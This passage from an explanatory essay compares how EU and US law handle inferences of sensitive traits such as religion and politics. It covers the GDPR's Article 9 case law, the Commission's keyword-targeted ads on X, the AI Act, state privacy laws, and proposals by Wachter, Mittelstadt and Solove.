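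The 2023 judgment goes further for mixed data. If a company collects data in one go and cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A collection of 3,200 tweets from one person, the usual amount in the studies of party and ethnicity, would almost always contain at least one remark about an election, an illness or a religious holiday.

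### Consent and public posts

The prohibition has ten exceptions, and a company that wants to profile people from their posts would mostly rely on one of two. The first is explicit consent to a specified purpose, and ticking a box to accept a website's general terms would not be enough. The other covers data the person has "manifestly made public", which could be read to include everything on an open account.

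The CJEU has narrowly interpreted the GDPR's exception for sensitive data that a person has manifestly made public. The person must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to everyone. Visiting a website does not meet this condition. Clicking a Like button meets it only if the user could actually choose who would see the click and knowingly made it visible to everyone. The exception also covers only what people disclose about themselves, so it doesn't apply when someone mentions a friend's religion in a public post.

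A user who writes "I'm a Muslim" on a public account has made their religion public, but the imagined user from Leeds, who asked where to buy halal meat, has made public only that question. The judges asked what the person meant to publish, rather than what others could infer from it. This undermines the argument that public posts may be profiled without consent. In a 2024 case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the court also held that someone who mentions their sexual orientation in a public discussion does not thereby allow a social network to use other data about that orientation for advertising.

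Under one of the remaining exceptions, researchers and statisticians can process sensitive data if EU or national law allows it and provides safeguards. This gives studies of ethnic inequality a possible legal basis without individual consent. Under another exception, a party, church or union can process sensitive data about its own members. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities, so a person who asks a chatbot to guess a neighbour's religion and keeps the answer private may not be breaking it.

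The judgments can also encourage services to infer sensitive traits. In the Russmedia case, the court ruled that a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23*, 2025). Woods expects that services will probably need automated tools for this and may have to scan everything. The marketplace would have to run a religion classifier on every advertisement to find all those that indirectly reveal someone's religion.

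### The Commission's advertisements on X

In September 2023, the European Commission's home affairs department paid X to show users in the Netherlands posts promoting a proposed law against child sexual abuse material. Critics call the proposal "chat control" because it could force services to scan private messages. The campaign broke the data protection rules for EU institutions, which are equivalent to the GDPR.

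The department also told X whom to exclude. According to noyb, the Vienna-based privacy group that Schrems leads, the excluded interests included "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Alternative für Deutschland", "Vox", "Giorgia Meloni", "#Qatargate", "Christian" and "Christian-phobia". Someone interested in Marine Le Pen is not necessarily a supporter, and "Vox" is also the name of an American news site and a make of guitar amplifier. But noyb argues that the only reason to exclude "brexit" from such a campaign is to avoid people who sympathise with Brexit. The words were proxies for political and religious views, and X's system inferred which users they applied to.

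The campaign lasted about ten days. In November 2023 noyb complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and the EDPS ruled on 13 December 2024. According to heise's *Advertising for chat control*, the Commission had defended the campaign as being in the public interest. The EDPS found that the Commission had processed data on people's political views without a legal basis. Although X had sorted the users, the Commission was responsible as a controller, meaning a body that decides why and how data are processed, and it did not need to see a list of conservatives to be liable for excluding them.

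The EDPS issued a reprimand but no fine, because the Commission had already stopped the advertisements. The decision came fifteen months after they began, and few of the excluded users can have known about them. noyb found out because someone examined the targeting information that X had to publish. noyb has also complained about X to the Dutch data protection authority, and it says many political parties in EU countries use the same technique.

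### Rules for advertisers, and a ban that misses text

The EU's Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with special-category data, even if users consent. The ban already applied to the largest platforms, including X, when the Commission's campaign ran. In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by the LinkedIn groups they belonged to, after campaigners complained that membership could reveal sensitive traits.

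The ban applies only to advertisements based on profiling. An advertiser who pays to appear beside videos of Ramadan recipes would reach a largely Muslim audience without anyone labelling the viewers. The advertiser could then learn which viewers clicked, much as it could with Facebook's old interest labels.

A separate regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. A campaign may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if it collected the data from the people themselves and they gave separate, explicit consent to that use. Even then, it may not use special-category data to profile them. The regulation's definition of political advertising includes messages designed to influence a legislative process, so it could cover a campaign like the Commission's. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which stopped legitimate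 campaign advertisements on their services as well as microtargeted ones.

Since February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned systems that use a person's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover inference from the words in a post, because biometric data come from technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The Commission's guidelines on banned practices draw the same line for software that detects emotions, counting the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric data but not the text they write.

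A program that guesses religion from profile pictures is therefore illegal in the EU under the AI Act, while one that makes the same guess from captions is not. Lawmakers were mainly concerned about cameras and faces, although text classifiers had existed for years when they drafted the ban. The gap matters less because Article 9 of the GDPR still applies to both programs. But the AI Act bans selling the picture-based program, whereas the GDPR mostly applies once somebody uses a program on people's data. Lawmakers can extend the list of banned practices, as they showed in June 2026, when the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval of a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn photographs into fake nudes.

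### The Digital Omnibus

A draft of the Commission's Digital Omnibus that leaked in early November 2025 would have undone the effect of the Lithuanian ruling by limiting Article 9 to data that directly reveal a trait. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as amending the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act to cut businesses' costs. The Commission dropped the Article 9 change before it published the proposal later that month, so inferred traits keep their protection in the proposed text.

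Two other parts of the proposal still matter for inference. One is a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. Developers would have to try to keep sensitive data out of their training sets. If removing what remained took disproportionate effort, they could leave it in, provided they stopped the model from revealing it. The exception would not permit anyone to profile a named person, but it would make it easier to train models on posts in which millions of people mention their religion or politics. From such posts, a model learns the correlations that let it guess the religion or politics of a stranger.

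The Commission's second proposed change was that information would not count as personal data for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person. Someone who compiled political profiles of pseudonymous Reddit accounts could then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to them. That argument would be weaker now that AI agents can link some pseudonyms to names for a few dollars.

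On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. They kept the existing definition and rejected the new one, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that they want to open up more personal data for AI training. Members of the European Parliament had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the sections on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. In mid-November 2026 the changes to the GDPR were still only planned, and the member states, Parliament and Commission had yet to agree on a common text.

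### Inferences under American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Judge Young relied on the right to free speech when he ruled against the deportation policy in *AAUP v. Rubio*, because no statute like the GDPR stops an agency from inferring a foreign student's politics. The Privacy Act of 1974 does restrict federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it protects only citizens and permanent residents and makes an exception for law enforcement.

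The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, can act against some companies. In December 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling lists of people's religious views, political activities and medical decisions, inferred from the location of their phones. The FTC's order stopped Gravy Analytics from selling such data but does not bind other brokers.

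Most of the detailed rules are state laws, and California's was the first to mention inferences. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, attitudes or similar traits. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that when consumers ask what a business knows about them, the business must disclose these inferences, even if it drew them from public sources. A business can withhold a trade secret, such as its algorithm, but must explain why.

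California's protection is weaker than Europe's. Businesses can generally infer a trait without asking first, and consumers have to object afterwards. The right to delete covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, which seems to leave out the business's own inferences. Californians can limit the use of their sensitive information only if a business handles it for the purpose of inferring characteristics about them, whereas European judges made the purpose irrelevant. California's approach is easier on a shop that happens to know who buys halal meat, but applying it requires finding out why the shop keeps the record.

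About twenty states now have general privacy laws. Colorado's rules, in force since 2023, define "sensitive data inferences" as guesses that a company uses to indicate someone's ethnic origin, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. The company usually needs consent first, but not for adults if the purpose is obvious, it deletes the inference within 24 hours and it meets certain other conditions. Some newer laws are stricter. Maryland's, which took effect in October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data even with consent.

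The lists of sensitive data in California, Colorado and Maryland law don't include political opinions, so a company in these states needs much less justification for guessing that someone is a Republican than for guessing that they are a Catholic. Americans are used to treating party as semi-public, and many states publish voter rolls that give each voter's registered party. The laws also mostly apply to companies above a certain size, so they don't cover ICE, the State Department or a person using a downloaded model.

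### X's rules for developers

Platforms can restrict inference by contract. X prohibits developers, the people and companies who get data through its official interface, from deriving or storing information about a user's health, political beliefs, ethnic origin, religion, sex life, sexual orientation or union membership, among other things. Unlike the lists in California, Colorado and Maryland, X's list includes political beliefs, and it applies worldwide. Developers may still analyse posts in aggregate if they store no personal data such as usernames.

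This exception suits pollsters and public-health researchers who need only totals. But correcting a total requires the classifier's error rates, which researchers can measure only by comparing its guesses with the stated traits of individual users. Researchers who store those guesses beside usernames, as most of the published studies did at some stage, are doing what the rule forbids, though users who volunteered their answers in a survey have agreed to part of this use of their data.

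X can cut off developers who break the rules. In 2016, X, then called Twitter, cut off Geofeedia, which sold social-media monitoring to the police, after the American Civil Liberties Union published details of the company's work. X usually relies on outsiders to discover such violations, because it can see which posts a developer downloads but not what a program then infers from them.

X's developer rules bind only people who accept them. A company that scrapes public pages, copying them with its own software, never signs the developer agreement. X sued one such company, Bright Data, and in May 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed its first complaint, holding that X could not use state law to control the copying of its users' public posts. The rules are even harder to apply to a web-browsing model that looks up one username. They also do not apply to X's own advertising system. X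 had a separate rule against targeting advertisements by politics or religion, but it still accepted the Commission's keywords.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protected the data people hand over much better than the conclusions others draw from that data. In a 2014 case about immigration files, the EU's Court of Justice had held that applicants could see the facts about themselves but had no right to the official's legal analysis of those facts. Wachter and Mittelstadt feared that the law would treat companies' guesses about people the same way.

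They propose a new right for "high-risk" inferences, those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before making such an inference, an organisation would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for it;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision in question;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

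Afterwards, the person could challenge an unreasonable inference.

Whether an inference meets the requirements depends on its purpose as well as its accuracy. A landlord who used the American tweet classifier to guess which applicants are Muslim would fail the reliability requirement. With the Indian name classifier, whose F1 was about 0.96 on full names, the landlord could meet that requirement but would still fail on relevance, because an applicant's religion has no bearing on whether they will pay the rent. The researchers who used the same classifier to count Muslim election candidates could probably justify it under every requirement.

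After an automated credit check, a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had led to the result. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of profiling that led to an important decision, learn the reason and have wrong data corrected.

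The proposal's duty to show that inferences are reliable could make an organisation collect more sensitive data, because proving that a religion classifier is accurate requires people whose religion is already known. The organisation could use a small group of paid volunteers, as researchers do, but the results might not hold for everyone else. The right to challenge an inference helps only people who know the inference was made. Someone who never sees an advertisement for a flat because of an inferred trait would not know there was anything to challenge, so the duty to explain inferences in advance would matter more, and a regulator would have to check the explanations.

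### Doing without the category

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that lawmakers should drop the category of sensitive data and regulate data according to the harm and risk that come from using them. His reason is that algorithms can infer sensitive traits from almost any personal data. If the law protects everything that allows such an inference, he argues, nearly all data become sensitive and most organisations are breaking the law. If it protects only direct statements, anyone can evade it by using proxies.

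The research on classifiers supports part of this. Common words such as "of" and "great" were mild evidence that an American Twitter user was White, and remarks about Taylor Swift helped a language model guess someone's party. But single posts, and users who post little, often reveal almost nothing. A collection of a thousand posts may well be sensitive, but calling every post sensitive would be an exaggeration.

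That makes the category difficult to apply, for reasons Solove explains. Whether a file reveals a trait depends on what else is in it and on the program used to analyze it. A current model may detect a good deal about religion in a file of comments where a 2014 classifier detected nothing. The company storing the file would then be holding sensitive data without having changed anything, and could hardly be expected to notice.

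Regulating harm often means acting too late to prevent it. A list of Muslim households is dangerous before anyone misuses it, and the person who compiles it can give a harmless reason. A ban on making the list is simpler to enforce than a judgement about what will happen to it. Solove's approach could allow for this by treating the list as a serious risk, but officials would then have to decide which traits are dangerous to list, and would probably end up with categories close to those in Article 9.

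Colorado's rule avoids much of the problem by regulating the act of inferring. The shop's sales records and the file of comments stay ordinary data until someone uses them to indicate a religion. The guess then requires consent, whatever data it came from. Courts could read Article 9 similarly for most purposes, although the CJEU's statements about mixed data and the irrelevance of purpose weigh against that reading.

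A rule about inferences would still miss cases like Facebook's housing advertisements, where the software may have sorted people by something close to race without recording anyone's race. In such cases there is no inference for a regulator to find or a user to ask to see. A regulator can still measure who was shown each advertisement, as happens under the American settlement with Meta, so Solove's focus on effects is the better guide for that kind of harm.
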